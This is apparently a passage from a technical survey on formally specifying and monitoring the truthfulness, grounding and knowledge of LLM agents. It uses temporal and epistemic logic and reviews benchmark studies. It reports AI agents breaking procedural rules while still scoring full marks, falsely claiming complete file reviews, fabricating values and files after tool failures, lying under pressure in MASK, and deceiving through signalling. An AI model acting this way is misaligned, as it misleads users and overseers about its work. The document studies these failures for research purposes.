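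Benchmarks that score only outcomes miss these violations. τ²-bench gives a run full marks if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer the right things. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge its traces against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

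That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common fault by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids but which seldom changes the outcome. More worryingly, in seven instances o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which an ordering rule is meant to prevent.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the exercise without a judge model, using 37 τ²-bench rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never completed all four without a violation. The same rule about messages was the main reason. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and violation-free attempts was 59% in retail, 26% in airline booking and 19% in telecoms, compared with 60%, 36%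 and 25% when only outcomes counted. This one rule about message format therefore explains nearly the whole gap in retail, while some real lapses remain in the other two domains. Other models had lapses too. In 46% of its successful telecoms runs, for example, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a correct outcome reached by breaking the rules a "corrupt success". They classified between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3, in airline booking) of successes on τ-bench as corrupt. GPT-5 also served as the judge. They checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

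Many of these faults are unrelated to the order of calls. False statements about the policy or the customer's data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline cases, 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 55% of Mistral's. Actions the policy forbids made up 35%, 30% and 24%, respectively. A monitor that checks only tool calls could catch some of those actions, but it would miss an agent that misquotes the refund policy and then processes the booking correctly.

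### Whose requirements these are

Benchmark policies are a biased sample of what people want from agents, because benchmarks have to be scored and this favours requirements that are easy to score. The 74% also comes from the few benchmarks with definite rules. In most of the others, the expectations appear only in the test data. Hong and colleagues first planned to recover written rules from the data of 20 such benchmarks, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. In a benchmark for sales software, one task requires the agent to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer counts as "qualified", while another requires it to answer nearly the same question, so no rule fits both.

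A count of written requirements also misses the many that people never write down. The office manager had no rule against explaining a schedule change with a colleague's diagnosis, and few managers would think to write one. Cao and colleagues exclude experts' tacit norms from their audit. The count probably misses more of the requirements that need judgement than of those that code can check, because definite rules are easier to write down.

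The figure is much lower for rules that developers write for their own agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the file in which programmers give standing instructions to the coding agent Claude Code. Of the 870 security rules that a language model picked out, only about 4% to 16% matched a control built into the product, depending on how close a match had to be. This is consistent with the Carnegie Mellon result, because Yan asked whether a ready-made control exists, while Hong and colleagues asked whether a programmer could write one. For example, "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no built-in control, but a separate scanner could look for them. Yan's sample is also biased, because it came from the top results of a code search, and the extraction method found only two thirds of the eligible rules.

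Even the line between checkable and uncheckable requirements is in dispute. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four language models sort 231 conditions, taken from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, into those a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut test cases, but on the regulations GPT-4o called 41 conditions checkable and Llama 3.1 called 145. The reference labels classify 153 (66%) as checkable, but a language model assigned those labels too, so they are weak evidence of the true number.

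The share of requirements that code can check depends as much on whether we count rules or individual conditions as on how we label them. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, so code cannot enforce the whole rule. If every rule had three conditions, and each condition independently had a two-thirds chance of being checkable, code could fully check only about 30% of the rules.

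## Truthfulness of what the agent tells the user

The manager's first complaint was that the email gave the team a false reason for moving the review. A manager who asks the assistant to "tell the truth" may want statements that are true, statements that the assistant believes, statements that its records support, or messages that aren't meant to mislead.

### Four requirements and four emails

Let says(S) mean that the agent asserts the statement S at the current step, B S that it believes S, and supp(S) that the trace so far supports S. Let aim(S) mean that the agent is sending a message to make the reader believe S. Each formula below must hold for every statement S.

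| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | G(says(S) → S) | What the agent asserts is the case |
| Honesty | G(says(S) → B S) | The agent believes what it asserts |
| Grounding | G(says(S) → supp(S)) | The trace supports what the agent asserts |
| Non-deception | G(aim(S) → B S) | The agent never tries to make anyone believe what it does not believe itself |

The formula for non-deception does not contain says(S), so it also covers beliefs that the agent tries to create without stating them.

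The formulas for truth and honesty follow *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which also calls a system *undeluded* if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it asserts only what it believes and believes only what is true. A true statement is not necessarily honest, since a speaker can state a fact they disbelieve.

Four emails show that the requirements are independent. Each fails the requirement in the right-hand column and meets the other three.

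| Email to the team | Circumstances | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The review is now on Tuesday at 10:00." | Omar arranged the review for Wednesday and mistyped the calendar entry. The assistant trusts the entry. | Truth |
| "The review is now on Tuesday at 10:00." | The entry is correct. The assistant thinks it is a typing error, but copies it because its instructions say to, and has no interest in whether anyone believes it. | Honesty |
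| "The review moved because the budget figures were late." | The assistant has guessed this, is convinced of it and happens to be right. Nothing it has read mentions the figures. | Grounding |
| "Priya can't come on Friday. The review is now on Tuesday at 10:00." | Both sentences are true, and the assistant has read and believes both. It wants the team to conclude that Priya's absence caused the move, which it does not believe. | Non-deception |

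The email the assistant sent fails the truth and grounding requirements. But it was honest, because the assistant had assumed that Priya's absence was the reason.

Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to truth rather than honesty, because an evaluator can check whether a statement is true without settling what, if anything, the system believes. They also worry that training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood. An agent that passes on another agent's report is like a company spokesperson, who may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false.

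Nobody always knows what is true, so they propose that systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard would excuse the email based on Omar's typing error, but not the one that invented a reason. It would also let through the misleading email made of true sentences. For such cases, they suggest asking a truthful system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would call its statement misleading.

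### One log, two calendars

Omar's typing error gives two runs for the indistinguishability test. In one, he arranged the review for Tuesday and entered it correctly. In the other, he arranged it for Wednesday but entered Tuesday by mistake. The calendar tool returns the same entry in both runs, and the assistant sends the same email. The email is true only in the first run, so the trace alone cannot determine whether it is true.

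Honesty and non-deception fail the test on other pairs of runs. Honesty fails because two runs can have the same log even though the assistant trusts the calendar entry in one and suspects a typing error in the other. Non-deception fails because, with the same log, the assistant can mention Priya's absence either to help or to mislead. Grounding cannot fail the test because it depends only on the log and the email.

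As with Omar's reason for the move, the remedy is to log the missing fact. If *tuesday* records the day he arranged, the rule is G(says_tuesday → tuesday). The monitor would have to get the day from a source such as the room booking, which could also be wrong. In practice, then, checking truth means checking grounding against a better record than the agent had.

### AgentLTL's grounding experiment

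Elkoussy and Perez built a test of grounding that needs no judge model. Let ent(a) be the set of names in the agent's final answer a, and out(τ) the set of names in the tool outputs of the trace τ. The answer is grounded if

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ).

A program uses text patterns to find the file paths, function signatures and identifiers in the agent's answer. It then looks for them among the files the agent opened and the names those files define. A file that the agent saw only in a directory listing does not count as opened.

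The formula compares only names, so it can miss unsupported claims. A version adapted to people, days and events would accept the assistant's email about chemotherapy, because every name in it appears in the calendar or Priya's message. But neither source supports the causal link the email makes with the word "because".

The experiment used 16 public Python repositories and asked ten questions about each, all of the form "which file defines this function or class?" Three models answered them, using tools to list directories and read files. Each model tried every question twice under a default prompt and twice under a strict one, which told it to state only what it had read and otherwise say it didn't know. This produced 1,917 valid traces. The table gives percentages of answers.

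| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

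Averaged over the six rows, about 5% of the correct answers were grounded, compared with 30% of the incorrect ones. Using this formula to filter out incorrect answers would have discarded nearly all the correct ones.

The small Qwen model often opened a file and then named it as the answer, although the function was elsewhere. These wrong answers passed because the path was in the trace. Long answers have the opposite problem, because a single unmatched name makes the whole answer fail. In one example, the large Qwen model had read eight pieces of source code and the program matched 53 of the 76 names in its answer, but the answer still counted as ungrounded.

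Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the correct but ungrounded answers come from the models' memory of their training data. They cite a drop in accuracy from 52% to 24% as repositories become less popular, but their appendix gives the reverse, 52% for the least popular repositories and 24% for the most popular. Popular repositories also tend to be larger and harder to search, so these figures do not show whether the models relied on memory.

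#### Refusals

An answer of "I don't know" contains no names, so it satisfies the formula whatever the agent has read. Under the strict prompt, refusals made up 16% of the small Qwen model's grounded answers, 71% of Gemma's and 92% of the large Qwen model's. The strict prompt therefore raised the grounding score of the two larger models mostly by making them decline to answer. Evans and colleagues point out that a system can likewise satisfy requirements for truth and honesty by asserting nothing. A developer has to add a separate requirement that the agent answer when it can.

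An agent can also mislead the user by giving a false reason for a refusal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) examined what an agent told the user after a tool returned nothing usable. Some replies invented a value, while others declined and claimed, for example, to have no access to account balances when the tool existed to look them up. One of these two faults occurred in 14.1% of replies overall. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported "ok" and returned a redacted value.

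Sethi and colleagues call both faults dishonest, but they measure grounding, since they compare replies with tool outputs. They reduced the rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. That statement was accurate at least 99.7% of the time, and a program can find it with a simple text pattern. These figures come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

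#### What a kappa of 0.09 means

Elkoussy and Perez also showed each trace and answer to a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. The judge and the formula agreed on 77.6% of traces. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the formula 20.9%. Two unrelated procedures with these rates would both accept 1.3% of answers and both reject 74.0%, so they would agree on about 75.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

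(0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09.

A kappa this low means that a developer cannot replace the judge with the formula or use the judge to check the formula. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to class imbalance, since both procedures reject most answers. Imbalance is only part of the explanation, because with the same acceptance rates, kappa would have been about 0.41 if the formula had accepted every answer that the judge accepted.

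They also conclude that the judge treats the formula as a necessary but not sufficient condition for grounding, but their figures imply otherwise. Agreement of 77.6% is possible only if about 2.5% of answers were accepted by both procedures, so the formula rejected roughly six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted.

The kappa does not show which procedure is right, because the experiment has no human labels for grounding. The two procedures also apply different standards. The judge assesses claims while the formula matches names, and the judge is instructed to treat any tool result as evidence, including the directory listings that the formula ignores. The overall figure also hides a large difference between models. Under the default prompt, agreement was about 98% for the two larger models, because both procedures rejected almost everything, and 54% for the small Qwen model.

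### Claims about the agent's own work

At the end of the morning, the assistant reported, "I have told the team why the review moved and freed the space you asked for." Statements like this are about the agent's own actions, which the trace records. A claim about which actions the agent took is therefore true exactly when it is grounded in the trace.

For a file f, let read_f be true when text from f enters the agent's context, and let claim_f be true when the agent says it has read f. Only claim_f is a semantic proposition. The requirement that the agent read f before saying so is "read_f before claim_f", which has the same form as "approve before refund".

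In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on 12 models. They gave the agents five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A program counted a file as read if the agent or any of its subagents saw at least one line unique to that file. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

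Even by this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review. They didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in fewer than one in five. The share of incomplete runs with a false claim or an undisclosed gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

How a developer writes the rule affects which model looks best. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs but never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54. A rule that only forbids false claims would favour Grok. Catching the silent cases requires another rule that a report on an incomplete review must disclose the gap. This rule is also a trace property.

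Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. These rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

Developers report the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. OpenAI had earlier blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported training on impossible tasks and rewarding the admission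 of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still explicitly claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

Other claims are about the effect of an action, and the agent's own records may not show whether they are true. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database on τ²-bench. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline booking tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Labeling these claims as false is approximate, because a task can fail even when the reported action took place, but a manual check confirmed 92 of 100 labels.

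In telecoms, the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer there can also act on the system and see its state. Advani suggests that this independent verification may discourage false claims, but one such domain is not enough to establish the cause.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that emailed someone to say that a handbook was attached, although its tool call contained no attachment. A rule that checks the call's arguments would catch that. The paper also describes an agent that never confirmed a flight reservation but entered it in the user's calendar as "confirmed". This case is harder because if the agent reads the calendar the next day and reports the booking, the new trace supports its statement.

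Fabricated files cause the same difficulty. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found that agents guessed results, switched to other sources and fabricated local files. A definition of grounding should therefore exclude evidence written by the agent itself, and identifying such evidence requires keeping the traces of earlier sessions.

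### MASK and the measurement of belief

An agent that falsely claims to have read a file may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. Smyth and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between these cases, since the user is misled either way. An evaluator who wants to distinguish them has to measure what the model believes.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) establishes what a model believes by asking it. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false. The benchmark also asks about the same proposition three times in separate, neutral prompts, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. If they are not, the model is treated as having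 no belief on the matter, so it cannot be lying about it.

MASK measures *honesty* by comparing the statement a model makes under pressure with its belief, and *accuracy* by comparing that belief with the facts. Accuracy in this sense is what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate and repeats its error under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten widely used models, rates of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, so their scores matter less than the finding that greater accuracy did not bring greater honesty.

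MASK counts only explicit false statements, not omissions or misleading truths, so it would not catch the email about Priya's absence. Ren and colleagues define lying as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is intended to make someone accept it, but they build the intention into the prompts and don't test for it separately.

### Deception without a false statement

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines belief and deception only in terms of behaviour. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. An agent S *deceives* an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. This is narrower than a breach of the non-deception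 formula above, because a failed attempt to deceive also breaches that formula.

Their example is a game in which nobody says anything. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for taking the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

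If the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. Since nine in ten signallers are strong, the opponent does best to leave a defender alone. A weak signaller therefore deliberately gives the opponent a false belief, and the opponent acts on it. The email about Priya works the same way if the team believes that her absence caused the move and so doesn't ask about the budget.

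Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that detects deception by checking every possible starting situation of a game. It blocked deceptive strategies in two small games when used during training. The program needs a model of the whole game, including how the other player would respond, and nobody has such a model for an office assistant and its readers.

Under these definitions, deception is not a property of single runs. In one run, a weak signaller defends and the opponent does not attack. If the opponent would have attacked on learning that the signaller was weak, the opponent holds a false belief and the signaller has deceived it. If the opponent would never attack, it has no belief about the signaller's strength, so there is no deception. The run is the same in both cases, which differ only in what would have happened in another run. Honesty as MASK measures it also fails the system-dependence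 test, because the same statement can change from honest to a lie when the model's answers to the neutral questions change.

Grounding is therefore a trace property if the semantic proposition "the trace supports this statement" is available, and truth is a trace property if the trace also records the relevant facts. Honesty also depends on the agent's beliefs, and non-deception depends on its beliefs and aims. When beliefs and aims are defined by how the agent would behave in other circumstances, as in MASK and the signalling game, logging more of the run is not enough to determine them.

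## What the agent knows when it speaks or acts

An assistant can be right by luck. In one of the emails above, it correctly guessed that the review had been moved because the budget figures were late, although nothing it had read supported the guess. A manager who relies on such messages will want the assistant to assert something only when its information rules out every other possibility. Computer scientists formalized this idea in the 1980s for networks of computers that have to act on partial information.

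### Runs, local states and the operator K

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, gave the theory its textbook form, and Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, restates its basic definitions. At every moment of a run, each agent has a *local state*, which holds the information it can use to choose its next action. The state of the environment covers everything else. A *point* is a moment in a run, and two points are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local state is the same at both. A *system* is the set of runs that can happen. One clause then defines the knowledge operator:

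The agent knows p at a point, written K p, if and only if p holds at every point of the system that the agent cannot distinguish from that one.

An agent cannot distinguish a point from itself, so K p implies p, and no agent can know a falsehood. The clause for K also implies that an agent that does not know p knows that it does not.

K can appear inside temporal formulas, so F K p means "the agent eventually knows p". With several agents, each has its own operator, written K₁, K₂ and so on.

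Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, stress that this notion of knowledge is external. A designer uses it to reason about a machine from outside, and the machine cannot answer questions based on it. The classical approach in AI instead ascribed knowledge to a program based on what its data structures stored. Moses uses a bedside lamp to show how little the external notion requires. A switch in the "on" position knows that the lamp is lit if and only if the bulb never burns out in any run of the system.

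### Three requirements

Let says(S) again mean that the agent asserts S. Let backup_f mean that file f has a backup, and meant_f that f is the file the user means. The abbreviation *which* stands for "K meant_f for some file f", that is, the agent knows which file the user means.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assert only what you know | G(says(S) → K S) |
| Delete nothing unless you know it has a backup | G(delete_f → K backup_f) |
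| Ask when you do not know which file the user means | G((request ∧ ¬which) → X ask) |

The position of K matters in the asking rule. Suppose the manager says "delete the old export" and the drive holds one export from 2023 and one from 2024. The assistant knows that the manager means one of the two, because this is true in every run it cannot rule out. But it does not know which one, so *which* is false and it has to ask. The X makes it ask immediately, whereas F(ask ∨ which) would allow it to look through the mailbox first.

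An agent that always asks also satisfies the rule, so a developer may want to add G(ask → ¬which), which forbids needless questions.

Whether an agent knows which file to act on also depends on how it can describe the file. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* requires an agent to know a recipe for an action and to be able to identify the action's parameters. Both conditions apply to descriptions of actions, not to the actions themselves. An assistant may be able to delete `import_logs` without being able to delete "the only record of last week's import", even though they are the same folder. Since a delete tool takes a path, f in the formulas should range over paths.

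### A delete tool that answers "accepted"

Suppose the delete tool does not wait for the deletion to finish. It puts the job in a queue and answers "accepted". The following two runs are possible:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant asks the tool to delete `old_exports` | The same | Its own call |
| 2 | The tool queues the job | The same | "accepted" |
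| 3 | The server deletes the folder | Another program has locked the folder, and the deletion fails | Nothing |
| 4 | The assistant reports "Files deleted" | The same | Its own message |

Let *gone* mean that the folder is no longer on the drive. At step 4 of run 1, *gone* is true, and so is the report. But the assistant has the same local state at step 4 of run 2, where *gone* is false. The assistant therefore does not know in run 1 that the folder is gone (K *gone* is false), and its report breaks the rule against asserting what the agent does not know.

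Suppose no program in the office can lock folders any more, so run 2 is no longer part of the system. Run 1, in which nothing tried to lock the folder, can go as before, with the same answer from the tool and the same report. At step 4, *gone* is now true at every point the assistant cannot distinguish from the actual one, so K gone holds and the report complies.

This is the system-dependence test. The run itself did not change, but the verdict on it did, because another run became impossible. "Assert only what you know" is therefore not a property of single runs. A record of the server's behaviour in run 1 would show whether the report was true, but not whether the assistant knew it. Moses makes the same point with the example of a message from Alice to Bob that arrives after one time step. Alice knows it has arrived if the system delivers every message in one step, but not if messages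 can get lost.

The assistant can also learn that the folder is gone without any change to the office. If it lists the drive's contents before reporting, `old_exports` appears only if the deletion failed. Its local states in the two runs now differ, so it knows *gone* in the successful run. (Halpern and Moses (2000), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe communication in general as a change in what the parts of a system know.) But if the listing can come from an outdated cache, there is another run in which the folder is missing from the listing and still on the drive, so the assistant does not know *gone* even when the deletion has worked.

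### What the knowledge-of-preconditions principle proves

Few specifications mention knowledge. For example, a bank requires that its cash machines pay only customers with enough money in their accounts, which is a condition on the accounts. By Moses's *knowledge of preconditions* principle, if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing φ is also a necessary condition for it. A cash machine that has lost contact with the bank must therefore turn away even a customer who has enough money, because it cannot check the balance.

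The proof assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. Suppose the assistant reports "Files deleted" at some point without knowing *gone*. By the definition of K, there is a point the assistant cannot distinguish from this one at which *gone* is false. The assistant has the same local state there, so it makes the same report, which is false. This means *gone* is not a necessary condition for the report. Therefore, if no run of the system contains a false report, the assistant knows *gone* whenever it reports a deletion.

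The theorem and the fact that K p implies p together imply that every run of a system satisfies G(says(S) → K S) exactly when every run satisfies G(says(S) → S). For a whole system, "assert only what you know" is therefore no stronger than "assert only what is true", which is a trace property if the trace records the facts. The two rules differ on single runs, since the lucky report in run 1 violates only the knowledge rule. The backup rule reduces in the same way to "delete only what has a backup".

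The asking rule, which requires the assistant to ask what the manager means unless it already knows, is not a trace property. Suppose an assistant answers "delete the old export" with "All right" and asks nothing. If the system's only possible run is one where the manager means the 2023 export, the assistant knows which export that is and need not ask. The same holds if the only possible run is one where the manager means the 2024 export. But if both runs are possible, the assistant doesn't know which export the manager means, so it breaks the rule in both. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, so whether a run satisfies it cannot depend on which other runs are possible.

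A language model usually samples its output at random, so its local state does not determine its action. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover such agents. When the fact is settled before the action, a model that can produce the report from a certain local state can produce it at every point with that local state, including those where the folder is still there. A system that contains every possible random draw therefore contains a false report.

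When an enforcer such as Agent-C decides whether a call goes through, the relevant local state includes both the model's and the enforcer's, so the knowledge doesn't have to be in the model. For example, the enforcer can satisfy the backup rule by looking up the backup, even if the model has never checked.

#### Order across several agents

When different agents perform the steps, even an ordering rule requires knowledge. Moses proves that if agents 1, 2 and 3 must act in that order, and ψ is a necessary condition for agent 1's action, then agent 3 can act only if it knows that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows ψ (K₃ K₂ K₁ ψ). The theorem assumes that ψ stays true once it is true, and that each agent remembers having acted.

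Suppose one agent records the manager's approval, another prepares a list of files, and a third deletes them. The deleting agent needs evidence that the list came from an agent that had evidence of a recorded approval. Moses cites an older result that, in systems without clocks or limits on delivery times, only a chain of messages through the agents in that order can provide this evidence. A monitor with access to all three logs could confirm that the calls came in the right order even if the deleting agent lacked this evidence and acted at the right time by luck.

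### Knowledge and HyperLTL

Since K compares runs, HyperLTL can express many rules about knowledge. Let v stand for everything the agent sees at a step, and assume that it forgets nothing and can count steps. "Assert only what you know" then becomes

∀π ∀π′ [((says(S)_π → S_π′) U (v_π ≠ v_π′)) ∨ G(says(S)_π → S_π′)].

If two runs have looked the same to the agent so far, whatever it asserts in one must also be true in the other. Runs 1 and 2 of the delete tool violate this requirement. The asking rule can also be stated by comparing only two runs at a time. If the runs have looked the same so far but the user means a different file in each, the agent must ask which file the user means.

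A developer might also want the agent to find out what became of each deletion:

G(delete → F(K gone ∨ K ¬gone)).

The two logics differ on requirements that the agent "eventually know" something. Such a requirement may need any number of runs to agree at the same moment, like the requirement that every run have a backup at one shared step.

In the other direction, Bozzelli and colleagues give an example of a requirement that K cannot express: there are two runs that differ in p at one step and have the same value of p at every later step.

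Bozzelli and colleagues then define a logic that covers both. It adds operators for the past and a quantifier over all runs at the current step. K p becomes "p holds now in every run that has matched this one in everything the agent could observe". Translating a formula takes time proportional to its length and needs only two run variables.

The larger logic can also express *distributed knowledge*, which is what a group of agents would know if they pooled their information. For example, one subagent may have seen that last night's backup finished, and another may have seen that the backup covers `project_archive`. They would have to combine these facts to know that the archive has a backup. No combination of the individual K operators can express distributed knowledge. An algorithm can check the logic's formulas against any finite system, but each alternation of quantifiers can add another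 exponential to the computation required.

### Computing knowledge in advance

Someone who prefers ordinary temporal rules has a good reply to all this. Once the set of runs is fixed, whether K p holds depends only on the agent's local state. A developer can go through the local states beforehand and mark each one at which p holds in every run. If *known_gone* is the resulting proposition, the rule becomes

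G(says(gone) → known_gone),

which is an LTLf formula that a monitor can check. For the delete tool, *known_gone* is false after "accepted" and true after a listing without the folder, provided that the listing is always current.

Finkbeiner and colleagues use a similar substitution to show that HyperQPTL can express K. They replace each occurrence of K p with a fresh proposition and require that wherever this proposition holds, p is true on every trace that has looked the same to the agent so far. Checking that condition still requires comparing runs.

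Developers already do something like this by hand when they write an ordering rule such as "List the drive before reporting a deletion." The rule is sensible because a current listing gives the agent the knowledge it needs, but it works only while listings are current. If the vendor adds a cache, the agent's traces may look the same as before and still satisfy the rule, even though the agent no longer knows that its report is true. Somebody then has to compute *known_gone* again, but the log will contain no sign that this is necessary.

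#### Why the set of runs is hard to fix

Nobody can list every possible run of a language model with open-ended tools. A tool that returns a string of 100 lower-case letters has 26¹⁰⁰ possible answers, and an agent with a web browser or a command line can meet situations that its developer never thought of. So the developer has to describe the possible runs in general terms, and what the agent is considered to know depends on that description.

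What an agent knows also depends on how other agents behave. Moses describes four agents in a line, each with a number. The first agent must print the largest number. It has 75 and receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the first agent now knows that the maximum is 100. If the neighbour reports only its own number, an agent further down the line could still have 150. Similarly, when a subagent reports "no problems found", the main agent knows that the files are clean only if the subagent never reports this without reading all of them. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents often claimed a complete review without having done one. A new model version can change what the main agent can conclude from the same message.

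Rules about knowledge can affect the set of runs they refer to. For example, an assistant that acts predictably and is the only sender of reminders might be told to "send a reminder if and only if you know that no reminder will go out today". If it sends one, it did not know that none would go out, so it should not have sent it. If it sends none, it knew that none would go out, so it should have sent one. No set of runs fits the instruction. If "no reminder" is changed to "a reminder", two sets fit, one with the reminder sent and one without. The three rules in the table avoid this problem if they concern facts that are already settled when the agent acts and the agent can tell which step it has reached. A developer can then work out the possible runs one step at a time.

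### Rare failures and degrees of belief

K is also so strict that the assistant doesn't know the files are gone if the disk controller misreports a deletion in even one possible run, however unlikely. If the developer leaves out unlikely runs, the verdicts depend on the cutoff they choose. The obvious alternative is to require that when the agent reports a deletion, the files are gone with a probability of, say, at least 95%.

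Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, show how such a requirement constrains what the agent believes. The agent's degree of belief in φ is the probability of φ given its local state. Their main theorem is that the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts. The theorem requires that, given the agent's local state, whether it acts is independent of φ. A model that samples its next call from its context meets this condition for facts such as whether a backup exists, because, given the context, the random draw does not depend on them.

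If φ must be true with probability 1 − ε², then the agent's degree of belief in φ is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the runs in which it acts. With ε = 0.1, a 99% requirement means that the agent is at least 90% sure of φ in at least 90% of those runs.

That still allows bad behaviour. In an example from Zamir and Moses, Alice and Bob should fire together, and whenever Alice fires, Bob must fire too with probability at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which is lost with probability 0.1. Bob fires if he receives at least one, which has probability 0.99, and tells her "yes" or "no" over the same unreliable line. Alice fires whatever she hears. This meets the requirement, but with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, Bob receives neither message and his "no" reaches Alice, so she fires although she is certain that he will not.

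By the same arithmetic, an assistant could meet the overall requirement even if, in 0.9% of cases, it reported "Files deleted" right after reading that the deletion had failed. Developers should therefore apply the threshold to the agent's degree of belief each time it speaks, rather than to how often it is right overall. Under the independence condition, an agent that always meets the threshold also meets the overall requirement.

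### Logical omniscience

An agent that knows p also knows everything that follows from p in the system, because whatever follows from p is true at every point where p is true. It therefore knows every theorem of arithmetic. An assistant that has read a listing of 4,000 files "knows" their total size, even if the underlying model cannot add that many numbers. Philosophers and logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and it is the standard objection to K as an account of what people or machines actually know. Moses accepts that the definition does not account for how hard it is to work out what one knows.

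The objection weakens the rules only when K p is true. If K p is false, the agent's information is compatible with p being false, so no reasoning from that information could have established p. A finding that the assistant did not know the files were gone therefore holds however well the model reasons. If K p is true, the agent had enough information to establish p but may not have used it. For example, it could guess the total size of the 4,000 files, and the assertion rule would accept the guess if it was right.

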